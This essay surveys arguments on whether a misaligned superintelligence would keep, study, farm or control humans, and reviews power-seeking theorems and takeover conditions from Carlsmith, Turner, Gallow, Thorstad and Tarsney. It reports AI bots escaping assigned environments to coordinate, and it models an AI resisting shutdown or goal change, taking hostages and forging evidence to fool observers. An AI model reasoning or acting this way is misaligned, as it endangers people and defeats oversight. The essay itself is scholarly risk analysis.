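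Soares could point to real systems, unlike Omohundro, whose chess robot was imaginary. TMZ's *A.I. Expert Warns Robots Are Already Exhibiting Human-Like Behavior* (2026) reports his account of an experiment in which more than 1,000 AI bots were supposed to work separately on cybersecurity challenges. Some broke out of their assigned environments, created an unauthorised message board and worked together. Soares thought their human-sounding talk of "sacrifice" might come partly from their training text. He was more worried that they could recognise they were breaking their instructions and did so anyway. The episode is some evidence for the second step of the argument, because the bots acquired means that nobody had given them, but it does not show that they sought power over people.

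Soares told the broadcaster Tucker Carlson that truly intelligent AI systems would have pursuits of their own, according to *Cómo la superinteligencia podría destruir el planeta* (2026) by the Russian state broadcaster RT en Español. Soares also said in the interview that nobody yet knows how to make AI care about people at all, according to *What If AI Treats Us Like We Treat Animals?*, an article by the animal rights group Rise for Animals.

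The article also quotes a television interview in which Soares described AI "treating humans like we treat any other animal". By the group's account, he meant that AI would gain power, use up critical resources and make the world uninhabitable for people, with the excuse "Sorry, it's nothing personal." An interviewer compared this to poisoning the ants in her kitchen, which she does to get rid of them rather than out of hatred.

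People also breed cattle, keep dogs and put rare species in zoos, and none of this requires hatred either. Soares's comparison, as the group reports it, is with animals that are in the way or lose their habitat, so it describes removal. The group also suggests that AI might farm people. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Researcher Claims Humanity Will Be Placed in 'Zoos' for 'Scientific Purposes'* (2026) reports that the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo warned the same month that people might become a protected curiosity, like animals in a zoo. An AI would need some use for living people to treat them like cattle or zoo animals, but not to treat them like the ants.

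## Keeping people for study or as a bargaining asset: arguments since 2012

An AI whose machines could do every human job might still want to keep people, either to learn from them or to exchange them for something else. Proponents of this argument usually claim that the AI would gain from trade and also that killing people would destroy something it could never replace.

In 2012 a researcher preparing a survey of responses to AI risk asked the members of an online forum where they had seen this claim. The researcher had found it only in Butler's letter of 1863 and in a philosopher's argument, based on Kurt Gödel's work in logic, that human minds can see truths no machine can prove. One reader joked that if people could do this, machines might keep them in "truth farms", judging logical formulas all day. Another mentioned Vernor Vinge's suggestion that people could serve as a backup, because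 they would build thinking machines again if the existing ones all failed.

One participant made a more serious case that many superintelligences would preserve human history and run simulations of it, but did not claim that nearly all would. The participant reasoned that even a superintelligence that wanted only gold atoms would need to know what aliens it might meet in space, and that human history is an important clue to how intelligent life develops.

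Others replied that this motive would not protect anyone's quality of life. An AI could study simulated people, brains in vats or the inhabitants of a staged town, and a faithful copy of history would include its miseries. One critic thought a single generation would supply more than enough data, while the participant expected the study to last billions of years. Another argued that even if people supplied data endlessly, keeping them would have to be the best use of the resources it took. The AI could study its own history and that of other AIs with fewer resources. It could also test its theories on new life forms it designed or people it raised for the purpose, whereas human history happened only once.

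### People as evidence

Alexey Turchin's *Message to Any Future AI* (2017) offers about forty arguments meant to persuade an AI that exterminating people is against its interests. It is addressed to a "Young AI", which has begun to improve itself but is not yet superintelligent. In a revised version, Turchin (2021) argues that any AI will want to simulate the human past to help it estimate how often civilizations produce an AI like itself. This estimate could help it work out why people have seen no sign of aliens (the Fermi paradox) and what kinds of alien AI to expect. Killing everyone early on would make the simulations harder.

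An AI studying the events that led to AI would not need living people for long, because people born centuries later would be poor evidence about those events. Records, genomes and brain scans would be better. Turchin estimates that a few milligrams of advanced computing material could store information about humanity.

*Instrumental Convergence to Complexity Preservation* argues that records might not be enough. The essay treats learning as compression, in which a system finds patterns in data and stores them in a shorter form. An AI would learn nothing new about the world from a simulation, which only unpacks patterns the AI already has. Living people keep producing new ones. Interfering with them would spoil this data, much as text written by one chatbot can spoil the training of the next. An AI that was safe from human attack would therefore leave people alone, perhaps so discreetly that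 they never learned it had escaped. The essay compares this to human efforts to protect isolated islanders from contact and to sterilize Mars probes.

This argument would give an AI a reason to keep a large and free population even if it cared nothing for people. But simulation is more useful than the essay suggests. A chess program knows all the rules from the start and still becomes a much better player by playing against itself. The essay's example is a paperclip-making AI that studies people in case it must fight an AI that makes screwdrivers. It could probably learn more by building test rivals and fighting them than by watching another century of human politics. An AI that refused to disturb its data would also not intervene to stop a famine.

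Elon Musk has turned a similar idea into a safety plan for his company xAI, whose mission is to understand the universe. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026, Musk said that an AI with this mission would want to see how humanity develops. He argued that if it eliminated people, it would lose "the information associated with humanity" in exchange for a few more identical robots. Patel suggested that the AI could make a million different kinds of robots, give them their own star systems and leave people on Earth. Musk did not expect people to stay in control of anything vastly more intelligent than themselves.

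Musk usually compares people with rocks. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) objects that an AI would compare people with everything else it could make or do with the same resources. He adds that an AI that wants to know where humanity will go could most easily settle the question by making sure it goes nowhere.

AIs that keep people for study could also lose interest in them. The headline of The Hindu's *AIs won't really rule us, they will be very interested in us* (2017) is a reassuring prediction by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. In Scientific American's *Falling Walls*, however, he expects only some AIs to remain fascinated with life, "at least as long as they don't fully understand it".

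### Experiments on real and simulated people

An AI that only observed people might want them to behave naturally, but one that ran experiments would try to change one thing and hold everything else constant, which is harder when people are free. After Musk described this plan in July 2023, Scott Alexander's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023) replied that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, and "this rarely ends well for the fruit flies". A curious AI might let half of humanity flourish and make the other half suffer as a control group, or keep people in tanks and prod them. Fortune (2023) noted a resemblance to a 1967 short story in which a supercomputer keeps five survivors alive and tortures them.

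Alexander points out that even pleasant experiments end. He recalls that scientists have built colonies of contented rats, learned what happened, and gone back to testing how long rats would struggle before they drowned. He also doubts that training could produce exactly the curiosity Musk wants. For instance, an AI curious only about things that already existed might ban people from having children, because children would make its subject more complicated.

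An experimenter rarely needs everyone. If a measurement varies from person to person with a standard deviation of *σ*, the typical error in an average taken over *n* randomly chosen people is

*σ* / √*n*.

Increasing a study from ten thousand subjects to a million makes its average ten times as precise, but increasing it from a million to eight billion, 8,000 times as many people, makes the average only about 89 times as precise. An AI studying very rare conditions might need the larger number, but for most purposes it could stop much earlier. It would need even fewer people if it bred them to vary less, as laboratory mice are inbred to do. If they varied half as much, a quarter as many would give the same precision.

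Alexander suggests that the AI might also dissect a few thousand people to learn the basic principles, then use simulations instead of bodies. Overall, he predicts that a maximally curious superintelligence would scan everyone, destroy the originals as an inconvenience, and work mostly with simplified copies until it lost interest in them too.

Bostrom worried that some of those copies might be conscious. He uses the term "mind crime" for harm that an AI does to minds inside its own computations. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading guide to his 2014 book, gives the example of an AI that simulates people to learn about human psychology and then quickly destroys them. A simulated person is also easier to control than a prisoner, because the AI can pause, copy or restart the simulation.

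This could happen without any research programme. According to Arbital's *Mindcrime*, the best way to predict what someone will do may be to run a model so detailed that it is itself a person. An AI might run many models of each living human, and more of alien civilizations, so the number of victims could far exceed the human population. A very capable AI might avoid this by accident if it worked with probabilities for groups of people and never ran a whole mind, though *Mindcrime* warns that even an efficient model might contain enough of a person to be conscious. Nobody knows which computations are conscious. Researchers have proposed a "nonperson predicate", a test that clears a program only if it is definitely not a person, but finding a good one looks very hard, and an AI that did not care about people would have no reason to use it.

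### An option kept open

Turchin's broadest argument is that extinction is irreversible, so an AI that kills everyone may discover too late that it needed people. If it spares them, it can still kill them later if it finds a reason to. It might meet an alien AI that wants to buy information about people, or a benevolent AI that would pay for the people themselves. In 2023 three academics and a student made the same point in an open letter to a future superintelligence. They argued that an AI that expected to learn a great deal should keep its options open, and that recreating people might take more resources than preserving them. They asked the AI, if it was determined to kill everyone, to make sure first that it could bring them back.

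Turchin tries to show that keeping people alive would take very little of an AI's resources. He puts the weight of the International Space Station at 300 tons for six people (it is about 420 tons), but assumes that an AI could build habitats needing only 10 tons per person. Housing all of humanity would then take about 100 billion tons. The Earth weighs 60 billion times as much and makes up only about half of the easily reachable solid material in the inner solar system, so the habitats would take less than one part in a hundred billion of what the AI could use.

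That estimate covers keeping people alive in space stations, not preserving the Earth. Turchin says preserving the whole planet would take the most resources of any strategy for a young AI, and thinks that an AI trying to build collectors around the Sun quickly might take the Earth apart. He recommends against doing so, partly because asteroids may be easier to mine. He expects a small group of people to need only a base of several thousand tons or less.

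He sets out the whole case as a sum, which can be written as

*U* = *S* + *I* + *D* − *R* − *A*,

where *U* is the net value of keeping people, *S* the value of satisfying anyone who might be running the AI in a simulation, *I* the value of people's other uses, and *D* the value of honouring implicit deals with other minds. *R* is what the AI would gain by ending the risk that people pose, and *A* is the value of their atoms and habitat. Turchin expects all these quantities to shrink, relative to the AI's resources, as it spreads through space, and the benefits to stay ahead of the costs.

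But the calculation only compares keeping people with killing them, and leaves out the option of keeping fewer. According to a reply to the open letter, also from 2023, saving the sloth from extinction doesn't require a billion sloths. A few thousand people would be enough, in a space habitat where the AI could cut off life support or release sedatives if they rebelled. Billions of free people on Earth would be more dangerous because they might build another AI.

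Suppose an AI sees a 2 percent chance of discovering a use for people that is worth 200 units. Keeping people would then have an expected value of 4 units, before subtracting the disadvantages.

| What the AI keeps | Share of the option preserved | Cost | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 100% | 1 | 3 |
| A few thousand people and full records | 95% | 0.1 | 3.7 |
| Records only | 60% | 0.01 | 2.39 |

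The AI keeps a few thousand people. If it later learns to rebuild people from records well enough to preserve 98 percent of the option, the records alone are worth 3.91, and it no longer needs to keep anyone alive. Turchin accepts something close to this when he advises an AI that must kill people to do it reversibly, by freezing their brains or at least scanning them.

The chance of discovering a new use would also fall over time. One reader, answering the open letter in the role of an indifferent AI, said it would probably keep people while unsure of their value, but that the uncertainty would not last. Another told Turchin that an AI should give little weight to pleas from someone so anxious to survive. Turchin replied that it should still examine the arguments, and that a wish to live makes someone more likely to keep a bargain. He estimated a chance of about 1 percent that messages like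 his would make a dangerous AI safer.

### A signal to aliens or simulators

An AI might also preserve people to impress other civilizations. The economist Robin Hanson and his colleagues have suggested that advanced civilizations expand quickly through space, but are so rare and so young that their light has not yet reached Earth. If so, an AI from Earth might expect to meet others, perhaps after hundreds of millions of years. A more recent argument is that the AI could therefore benefit from preserving the people who made it, as evidence that it can restrain itself and tolerate weaker neighbours. This argument applies even if no aliens exist, as long as the AI cannot rule them out.

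How well this works depends on the AI's decision theory, its method for choosing between actions.

- Causal decision theory recommends the action that causes the best results. An AI that used it would spare people only if this seemed likely to bring about something it wanted, and would stop when they ceased to be useful.
- Evidential decision theory recommends the action that would be the best news about how things will turn out. Mercy might be good news, if merciful AIs tend to get on well with others. But an AI that thought ruthless AIs were more likely to survive might take it as bad news.
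- Functional decision theory tells an agent to choose as if it were choosing for everyone who decides by the same procedure. If the AI spares those weaker than itself, similar AIs elsewhere do the same, and it may one day be the weaker party.

Suppose that keeping people costs 1 unit, the chance of meeting a stronger alien AI is 1 percent, and good treatment by it would be worth 500 units. If the alien has a 10 percent chance of finding out how the AI treated its makers, and would reward it for treating them well, a causal reasoner values the signal at

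0.01 × 0.1 × 500 = 0.5,

and doesn't pay for it. Now suppose there is a 50 percent chance that the alien uses the same procedure as the AI to decide how to treat the weak. A functional reasoner gets

0.01 × 0.5 × 500 = 2.5,

and keeps the people, even if the alien never finds out. The result depends heavily on that 50 percent. It also assumes that an alien AI would see people and a weaker AI as similar cases. People rarely consider honey bees when they negotiate with each other, and AIs might give people no more thought.

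The possible audience includes anyone running a simulation. Turchin describes a proposal Rolf Nelson made in 2007. People would publicly promise that if they ever build a friendly AI, it will simulate hostile ones and switch off any that destroy the simulated humanity. A hostile AI could then never be sure it was not in such a simulation. It could also wonder whether the simulators were looking for ruthlessness. Supporters answer that an AI that cannot tell should avoid doing anything irreversible. The 2023 reply to the open letter dismissed the idea as religion for machines.

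A signal has to be hard to fake, and this may be the argument's most serious weakness. Aliens many light years away could not easily check whether people were well. An AI could alter people's brains so that they always seemed happy, or kill them and fabricate the evidence. Suppose the aliens think that half of all AIs are trustworthy and that every trustworthy one can show them contented people. If 90 percent of the untrustworthy ones can do so too, seeing contented people raises the aliens' confidence that an AI is trustworthy only from 50 to about 53 percent. If forgery is hard enough that only 10 percent can, their confidence rises to 91 percent. An AI that expects aliens to ignore the evidence has no reason to produce it, real or forged.

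Supporters reply, with only partial success, that an AI that really treated people well would want this to be easy to check, so it might invite observers or leave durable records. The open letter suggested that aliens may already have picked up radio signals from Earth and could tell the original humans from replacements. But telling them apart would not show how the originals were living.

Turchin stresses that keeping people would take few resources, but a ruthless AI could then do it too, so it would be a weak signal. Lavish treatment would be more convincing, and an indifferent AI would be less willing to provide it. AIs might also be able to inspect each other's minds and not need such signals, although an AI that opened its mind to a stranger would reveal its weaknesses.

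An AI could also hold people hostage. If another AI cared about them, the first could sell them to it or threaten to hurt them. *Superintelligence 12* lists blackmail among the reasons to simulate conscious beings. Hostages would only need to be alive and valuable to the other AI, and the AI holding them would gain nothing by freeing them before a sale.

### The comparison with egg farms

Yudkowsky and Soares answer many of these arguments together in *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They ask readers to imagine an AI that loves symmetry. Human bodies are roughly symmetrical, and people make symmetrical things such as car wheels, so perhaps the AI would keep people. Yudkowsky and Soares think that this fails at every stage:

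1. The AI could arrange the same atoms into something more symmetrical than people, or into factories that make symmetrical objects faster.
2. If its taste were so odd that only people would do, it could clone the most symmetrical person alive or engineer better ones.
3. It would get more symmetrical people from the same resources by storing them cheaply than by letting them live as they liked.
4. Even this might last only until it found something better.

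They compare the third stage to egg farming. People still have no more efficient way to make eggs than to let hens lay them, but farms that focus mainly on egg output keep hens in terrible conditions because that is cheapest. Farmers also replaced the chickens of a thousand years ago with faster layers, and bred some meat chickens with breasts so large that the birds cannot walk. Where conditions have improved, it is because some people care about chickens as well as eggs. Beef illustrates the fourth stage, since companies are now trying to make it without cows.

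Yudkowsky and Soares say that the argument applies equally to an AI that values truth or beauty, but that the mistake is harder to notice because these words sound nicer than "symmetry". They argue that today's people would not be the most efficient way to score highly on any measure of truth the AI used. In *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, they conclude that an AI that cared about truth above all else, the kind Musk hopes to build, would be lethal.

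The comparison with farmed chickens is a strong argument against the idea that usefulness guarantees good treatment, but it fits some uses better than others. A caged hen still lays usable eggs, but an AI that wanted to know how free people live would learn little from a captive society. The number of captives would also depend on their use. A farmer who wants twice as many eggs needs about twice as many hens, so farming has made chickens very numerous. When people are kept for data, each extra person tends to add less than the one before, so an AI that farmed people for information would probably keep far fewer of them than one that wanted something their bodies produced.

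### Many people, a few or none

| Use | Main substitutes | What the AI would probably keep |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence about how minds evolve | Records, scans and simulations | Nobody, once it had the data |
| Observation of undisturbed people | Simulations and a small reserve | Many free people at most, until its interest ran out |
| Experiments | Simulations and specially bred people | A few captives, then perhaps nobody |
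| An option for later | Records and a small group | A few captives, then perhaps nobody |
| A signal to aliens or simulators | Forgery and inspection of minds | Many free people if observers could check, otherwise few or none |
| Sale or blackmail | Simulated people | Captives, in whatever number the buyer would pay for |

An AI that also cared slightly about people might keep more of them, and in better conditions, than the table suggests. Without that concern, only observation and an honest signal give it much reason to leave large numbers of people free. Both uses assume that people are no threat to the AI, so even then it would have to stop them from building a rival or finding a way to switch it off.

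## Which goals would make control of people useful: results and objections since 2016

People might be useful to an AI as workers, research subjects or hostages, but an AI would take control of them only if its goals made this worth the effort. Since 2016, researchers have tried to identify such goals. Some have proved theorems about goals in general, and several philosophers have replied that these theorems predict much less about real AI systems than they seem to.

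### Five assumptions about goals

Carlsmith's report on the risk that misaligned AI will disempower humanity concerns systems that outperform the best humans at some kind of work that brings power, such as science, military strategy or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they understand the world well enough to see how power over people would help them. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his estimate of the risk by 2070 from about 5 percent to more than 10 percent.

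These abilities would let an AI look for ways to control people, but would not give it a reason to. Carlsmith later set out what else a rational attempt at takeover would require, including conditions on what the AI wants. Together with points from his critics, these conditions come down to five assumptions:

1. The AI cares about outcomes in the world, and not only about how it acts.
2. It cares about outcomes far enough ahead for control to pay.
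3. More resources keep helping it, even when it already has plenty.
4. No rule it follows and no concern for people outweighs the gain.
5. Its goals stay the same.

Even an AI that meets all five has to compare an attempt at control with its other options. The factors in Carlsmith's later framework can be put into one inequality. The AI makes the attempt only if

*p* × *S* + (1 − *p*) × *F* − *I* > *B*,

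where *p* is its chance of success, *S* the value of success, *F* the value of failure, *I* the strength of its objections to the steps it would have to take, and *B* the value of the best thing it could do without seeking control.

A hypothetical AI makes 10 units of a product a year while people are free, and it cares about total output over the next 20 years. It could spend two years trying to take control of people, making nothing during that time. It has a 90 percent chance of succeeding, after which it would make 15 units a year. If it fails, people will switch it off. Leaving people free would yield 200 units, while trying to control them would yield an expected 0.9 × 15 × 18 = 243. The table drops one assumption at a time.

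| What changes | Leave people free | Try to control them |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 200 | 243 |
| The AI places no value on output | 0 | 0 |
| It cares about only the next 5 years | 50 | 40.5 |
| It has no use for more than 10 units a year | 200 | 162 |
| It counts the use of force as a loss of 50 units | 200 | 193 |
| Its goal will change after 6 years whatever it does | 60 | 54 |

In each of the last five rows, the AI has no reason to seek control. The numbers are invented, and control would still be worthwhile in some of these cases if it raised output enough. The chance of success matters as much as the goals do. If that chance is 70 percent, control is worth only 189 units and the AI leaves people free, even though all five assumptions hold.

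Carlsmith thinks the classic arguments for AI risk rely heavily on *p* being close to 1. An AI that could take over very easily, in many different ways, would need only a little ambition to try. A weaker one would have to choose between fighting and cooperating, as Shulman described. Carlsmith also finds the assumption about time hazy. Companies will want AI systems that can make money over the next year, but this does not show that the systems will care about the whole future.

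### Power as a range of options

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) turned the informal argument that most goals call for survival and resources into theorems. The paper models an agent that moves between a finite number of states and receives a reward in each. The rewards represent the agent's goal. A discount factor *γ*, between 0 and 1, sets how much the agent values a gain one period later compared with the same gain now.

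They define the power of a state *s* as how well the agent could do from there, averaged over many possible goals:

Power(*s*) = ((1 − *γ*) / *γ*) × average of [*V*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)].

Here *R*(*s*) is the reward for being in state *s*, and *V*(*s*) is the largest total discounted reward the agent could collect by starting there. The formula subtracts *R*(*s*) because the agent is already in the state and cannot affect that reward. The fraction in front turns a total over an endless future into an average per period.

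In a simple example, each state's reward is drawn at random between 0 and 1. An agent that people have switched off stays in one state forever, so its power is 1/2, the average of a single draw. An agent that can settle in either of two states will pick the better one, so its power is 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws. With ten states to choose from, its power is 10/11, or about 0.91, and an eleventh raises this only to about 0.92. Each extra option adds less than the one before, so an agent with many options might not give up much to get more.

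The theorems are about how many goals favour each choice. For example, suppose an agent can accept shutdown, which leads to state A, or stay on and choose between states B and C. There are six ways to assign rewards of 1, 2 and 3 to the three states. A has the highest reward in two of them, and B or C has it in the other four, so a patient agent does better by staying on under four of the six goals. Turner and colleagues prove a general version. If one choice leads to all the options that another does, apart from their labels, and perhaps to more, then under certain conditions at least as many rearrangements of the rewards favour the first choice as favour the second. They apply a related result to the video game Pac-Man, where a patient player would avoid the ghosts under most reward functions, even though most of these are nothing like the game's real scoring.

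Nothing in these graphs represents people. Turner and colleagues conjecture that very patient agents would tend to gather resources at the expense of others, but they write that nobody yet formally understands when power-seeking disempowers other agents.

Whether control of people would be useful to an AI depends on how much free people add to its options and how much they take away, which the theorems do not determine. Suppose a graph in which an AI could reach two end states if it left people free and five different ones if it controlled them. If every end state is equally likely to be the best for the AI's goal, control leads to the best one in five cases out of seven. But free people also invent things, trade and make plans of their own. If their freedom gave the AI five end states and control gave it only two, leaving them free would lead to the best one in five cases out of seven.

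The theorems also describe agents that always make the best choice and see the whole state of their world, but trained systems rarely choose perfectly. Turner and colleagues include an example in which gaining power is a detour for most goals. They acknowledge that developers do not pick goals at random, but think it may be hard to specify a goal that does not reward harmful power-seeking.

### Influence that runs through people

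*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) studies an AI with a single known goal, using a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. The points in the diagram stand for the AI's decision, its reward, and other things, which can include a person's opinions.

Their "instrumental control incentive" combines two questions about some variable *X*: whether the AI can affect it, and whether the AI would gain by doing so. Take an AI that is already making the best decision it can, and imagine that *X* alone behaves as if the AI had made a different decision *d*. The incentive exists if, for every best policy, there is some *d* for which this changes the expected reward:

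E[*U* with *X* as it would be under *d*] ≠ E[*U*].

A diagram allows such an incentive only if arrows lead from the decision to *X* and on from *X* to the reward.

The main example is a system that recommends posts, earns reward for clicks, and could gain by changing its users' opinions. Suppose a calm article gets 30 clicks and leaves readers' opinions alone, so the next article gets 20. An inflammatory article gets only 25 clicks but makes readers angrier, so the next article gets 35. The system chooses the inflammatory article because it leads to 60 clicks in total, compared with 50 for the calm one. If readers saw the inflammatory article but kept their old opinions, the total would be 45. The other 15 clicks come from the change in their opinions, so the system has an instrumental control incentive on those opinions. It would also gain if readers had been angry to begin with, but it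 has no such incentive on their original opinions because it cannot affect them.

Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the system for the clicks that a separate model predicts from users' original opinions. In the example, the inflammatory article would then score 45 and the calm one 50. The separate model must accurately predict what the original user would click, so they propose training it on how each post would do if the system offered it alone. The redesigned recommender might still change people's opinions by accident, but doing so would not increase its reward.

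*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021), which applies the test to media platforms, explains that a suitable path in the diagram shows only that an instrumental goal may be present. If there is no such path, the goal is absent. The diagrams also don't measure how strong an incentive is, and they are only as good as the designer's knowledge of what causes what.

An AI like the one in the managed towns would have an incentive to influence people's work, their health and their ability to switch it off, because all three affect its chemistry results. That incentive is still far from instrumental control, which means lasting power over people. For example, a recommender can make its users angrier without ruling them, and an AI may best influence a worker's health by paying for a doctor.

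*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) claims more broadly that having more control over one's environment, including people, is useful for achieving almost any goal. The diagrams make this claim easier to check for any given AI. If the AI's machines did all the work and nobody could interfere with them, there might be no path to its goal that runs through people.

### Useful to have and rational to pursue

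Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, distinguishes between whether power would be useful for an AI to have and whether it would be rational for the AI to pursue it. Discussions of AI often conflate the two, but power might be useful and still be irrational to pursue. Gallow's example is that a billion dollars would help most people get what they want, but few try to become billionaires because of the time it would take and the likelihood of failure.

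Gallow imagines Sia, a superintelligent agent whose desires are a random sample from all possible desires. Whenever two actions have different expected consequences, infinitely many desires favour one and infinitely many favour the other. He still finds that Sia is biased towards actions that leave less to chance, towards keeping her desires as they are, and towards actions that give her more choices later. A bias here means only that she is more likely to choose an action than if she picked at random, so with four actions a 26 percent chance would be enough. He finds no general bias towards survival, resources or better technology.

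A common reply is that gaining power would have few drawbacks for a superintelligence. Gallow answers that a drawback is something an agent does not want, so this reply already assumes something about Sia's desires. He is right about agents with truly random desires. But if an AI wants some result in the world, lost time and energy are usually drawbacks, and greater ability would reduce them.

Critics have also questioned Gallow's set-up. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, point out that he mostly studies single decisions, whereas an AI would probably gain power at one stage and use it at another. In an online discussion, a reader suggested that most random goals would therefore favour gaining control early. Gallow replied that he was not at all confident what would happen then and stood by only what he had proved. Another critic objected that he treats how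 much Sia values one possible world as independent of how much she values any other, although a real agent would probably value similar worlds similarly.

Thorstad divides the argument into three claims: that power would help agents with many different goals, that many agents would pursue it, and that they would pursue it so far that humanity permanently lost control. Evidence for one claim is not enough to establish the next. For example, money is useful to Thorstad, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

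He makes three objections to the theorems of Turner and colleagues. One is that the theorems mainly concern avoiding shutdown, which an agent can do without taking over the world.

Another objection is based on a thought experiment in which engineers replace the single off state with Dreamland, a huge network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep for ever. Once the network is large enough, it offers more options than staying on, so the theorem implies that most goals favour going there. If agents would go there, engineers could easily fix the danger. But an intelligent agent might realise that one sheep-counting state is much like another, in which case the number of states is a poor guide to what it will do. That would also weaken the example with five end states under control and two under freedom, because the extra states matter only if the AI cares about the differences between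 them.

Thorstad also doubts that rearranging an agent's values shows how the agent could easily have turned out. In his example, he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, but it does not follow that he was lucky not to become one. If blackmail and murder are added to the list, most rearrangements describe a criminal, but his character is the same as before. Training could shape an AI's values in a similar way. Carlsmith accepts much of this and repeats the researcher Ben Garfinkel's comparison that most arrangements of car parts do not form a working car, yet people build working cars. It is an open empirical question whether developers can select an AI's motives as reliably as engineers assemble cars.

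As evidence that language models understand human values, Thorstad told GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer quickly, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. The model refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is good evidence that it could recognise what people would object to, but weaker evidence about its goals, because a system that understood human values without sharing them could give the same answer.

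### What can be predicted without knowing the goal

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) replies to Gallow and to an earlier version of Thorstad's paper, *What power seeking theorems do not show*. He agrees that nobody had yet given a satisfactory general proof and tries to supply part of one. In his model, a more powerful position lets an agent choose from a wider range of probabilities for each outcome.

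If one position offers everything that another does and more, an agent with a randomly generated goal is more likely than not to choose it. If it also lets the agent improve on the other position in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it and will run at least a small risk to reach it. Money, energy and computing power might come close to allowing such improvement. Survival usually offers more than destruction, because a surviving agent can still do nothing.

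Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and Tarsney proves that no ranking of positions by power can predict every such choice. The proof needs only three outcomes. In one position, an agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other two equally likely. In another, it can raise one outcome's probability to 60 percent, leaving the other two at 20 percent each.

| Agent | Value of ruling one out | Value of favouring one |
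|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: two outcomes worth 1, one worth 0 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Hard to please: one outcome worth 1, two worth 0 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

An AI's reasons for wanting power over people might depend on how easily it is satisfied. If it would be content with almost anything except shutdown, it could be satisfied once people had no way to switch it off. An AI that wanted one rare result might also want people's labour or data to help bring it about.

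Tarsney thinks the general argument is more predictive for an AI with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, which would let it bring about almost any outcome. Most goals would make such power tempting unless the AI already expected to do very well or seeking power had very large downsides. If the AI had many rivals, seeking power would be riskier and might prevent it from achieving other goals.

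Like Bales, Tarsney notes that one agent can gain power without another losing it. For example, if friends sharing a pizza would all accept whatever toppings any one of them chose, each has complete power over the order. Conflict arises when they want different things and will not give way. Tarsney leaves it to others to work out when an AI would have to disempower people to get what it wanted.

Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that the case for convergence needs an account of what it means to promote a goal. As Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung summarise his view, an action promotes a goal only in comparison with other actions, and seeking extreme power does not generally promote a goal better than seeking a moderate amount. They reply that seeking extreme power could better promote an open-ended goal such as "maximize pleasure", which has no limit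 in time or space, though perhaps not "have fun tonight". An AI with a more direct way to pursue its goal could still seek power as well, just as people who know that water is essential to life still look after their health in other ways.

### Several goals at once, and goals that change

Much of this work treats an AI as if it had one goal or one consistent set of preferences. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) objects that evolved agents such as people have many separate tendencies that usually help them survive and reproduce, rather than a single goal, and that a truly intelligent AI would need similar flexibility. AI systems also learn from texts that express many different human values.

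An AI with several goals may reject something that would help with one of them. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that self-preservation may serve one of an agent's goals without serving the whole set. For example, an AI that wanted to do chemistry and also to stop when people told it to would not serve both goals by resisting shutdown. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne similarly observe that nations want power but do not usually destroy all their competitors, perhaps partly because they give some weight to foreigners' welfare. An AI that gave a little weight to people's welfare might likewise not kill them, but it might still control them.

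Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung consider the objection that an AI might have no consistent goals, only habits that training has rewarded in particular situations. They doubt that this would remove the danger. A highly capable AI would need to plan, and a good planner would notice that power was useful. The habits themselves could also include seeking power if training had rewarded it.

An AI that tries to keep its goals would have more reason to control people, because people are the most likely to change those goals. Suppose that in the production example people will give the AI a new goal after 6 years unless it controls them. Leaving them free is then worth only 60 units by the AI's present goal, while control is still worth 243.

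Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* that rationality does not require an agent to protect its goals. An agent is instrumentally irrational if it has a goal and fails to take the means necessary to achieve it. Once an agent has given up a goal, it can no longer fail to pursue it in this way, so the change alone does not make the agent irrational.

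This is a reasonable point about what counts as a failure, but it doesn't refute Omohundro's argument that an AI judges a change to its goals beforehand, by the goals it still has. The AI could therefore have a reason to prevent the change even if the AI would not be irrational afterwards. Gallow's results also give some support to this argument, since Sia is somewhat more likely to avoid having her desires changed than she would be if she chose at random. Gallow distinguishes this tendency from a wish to survive, because an agent that dies has not changed its desires.

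Some goals are exceptions. In one of Gallow's examples, Sia wants only to press the left of two buttons as often as possible. Pressing it replaces this desire with a desire to press the right one, and pressing the right one restores the original desire. She can pursue her goal only by letting it change. An AI's goal could also include letting people correct it, in which case controlling them to prevent correction would defeat part of that goal.

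### What different goals imply for people

An AI whose goal is to produce ever more of something has the strongest reason to control people, as long as they help or hinder production. Bales suggests that such an AI might make people work as hard as possible and treat even slight interference as a threat. But if the AI values only the product, nothing protects people once machines can do their work more cheaply.

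**A target that can be fully met.** Suppose the AI in the production example has the goal of making 100 units in total, with no deadline. It will finish in 10 years if people leave it alone. An attempt at control would reduce its chance of finishing from 100 to 90 percent, so it has no reason to try. But if there is a 15 percent chance that people will switch it off first, cooperation gives it only an 85 percent chance of finishing, and attempting control becomes the better choice. A modest goal therefore protects people less when they are likely to interfere.

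An AI may still have a reason to take control after it meets its target. Bostrom described an AI whose task is to make at least one paperclip, and which takes over the world to check its work repeatedly and make spares. This would be worthwhile only if the AI cared about tiny increases in certainty and could take over with almost no downside. If checking raised its confidence from 99.9 to 99.99 percent, a 1 percent risk of losing the paperclip in a fight would far outweigh the gain.

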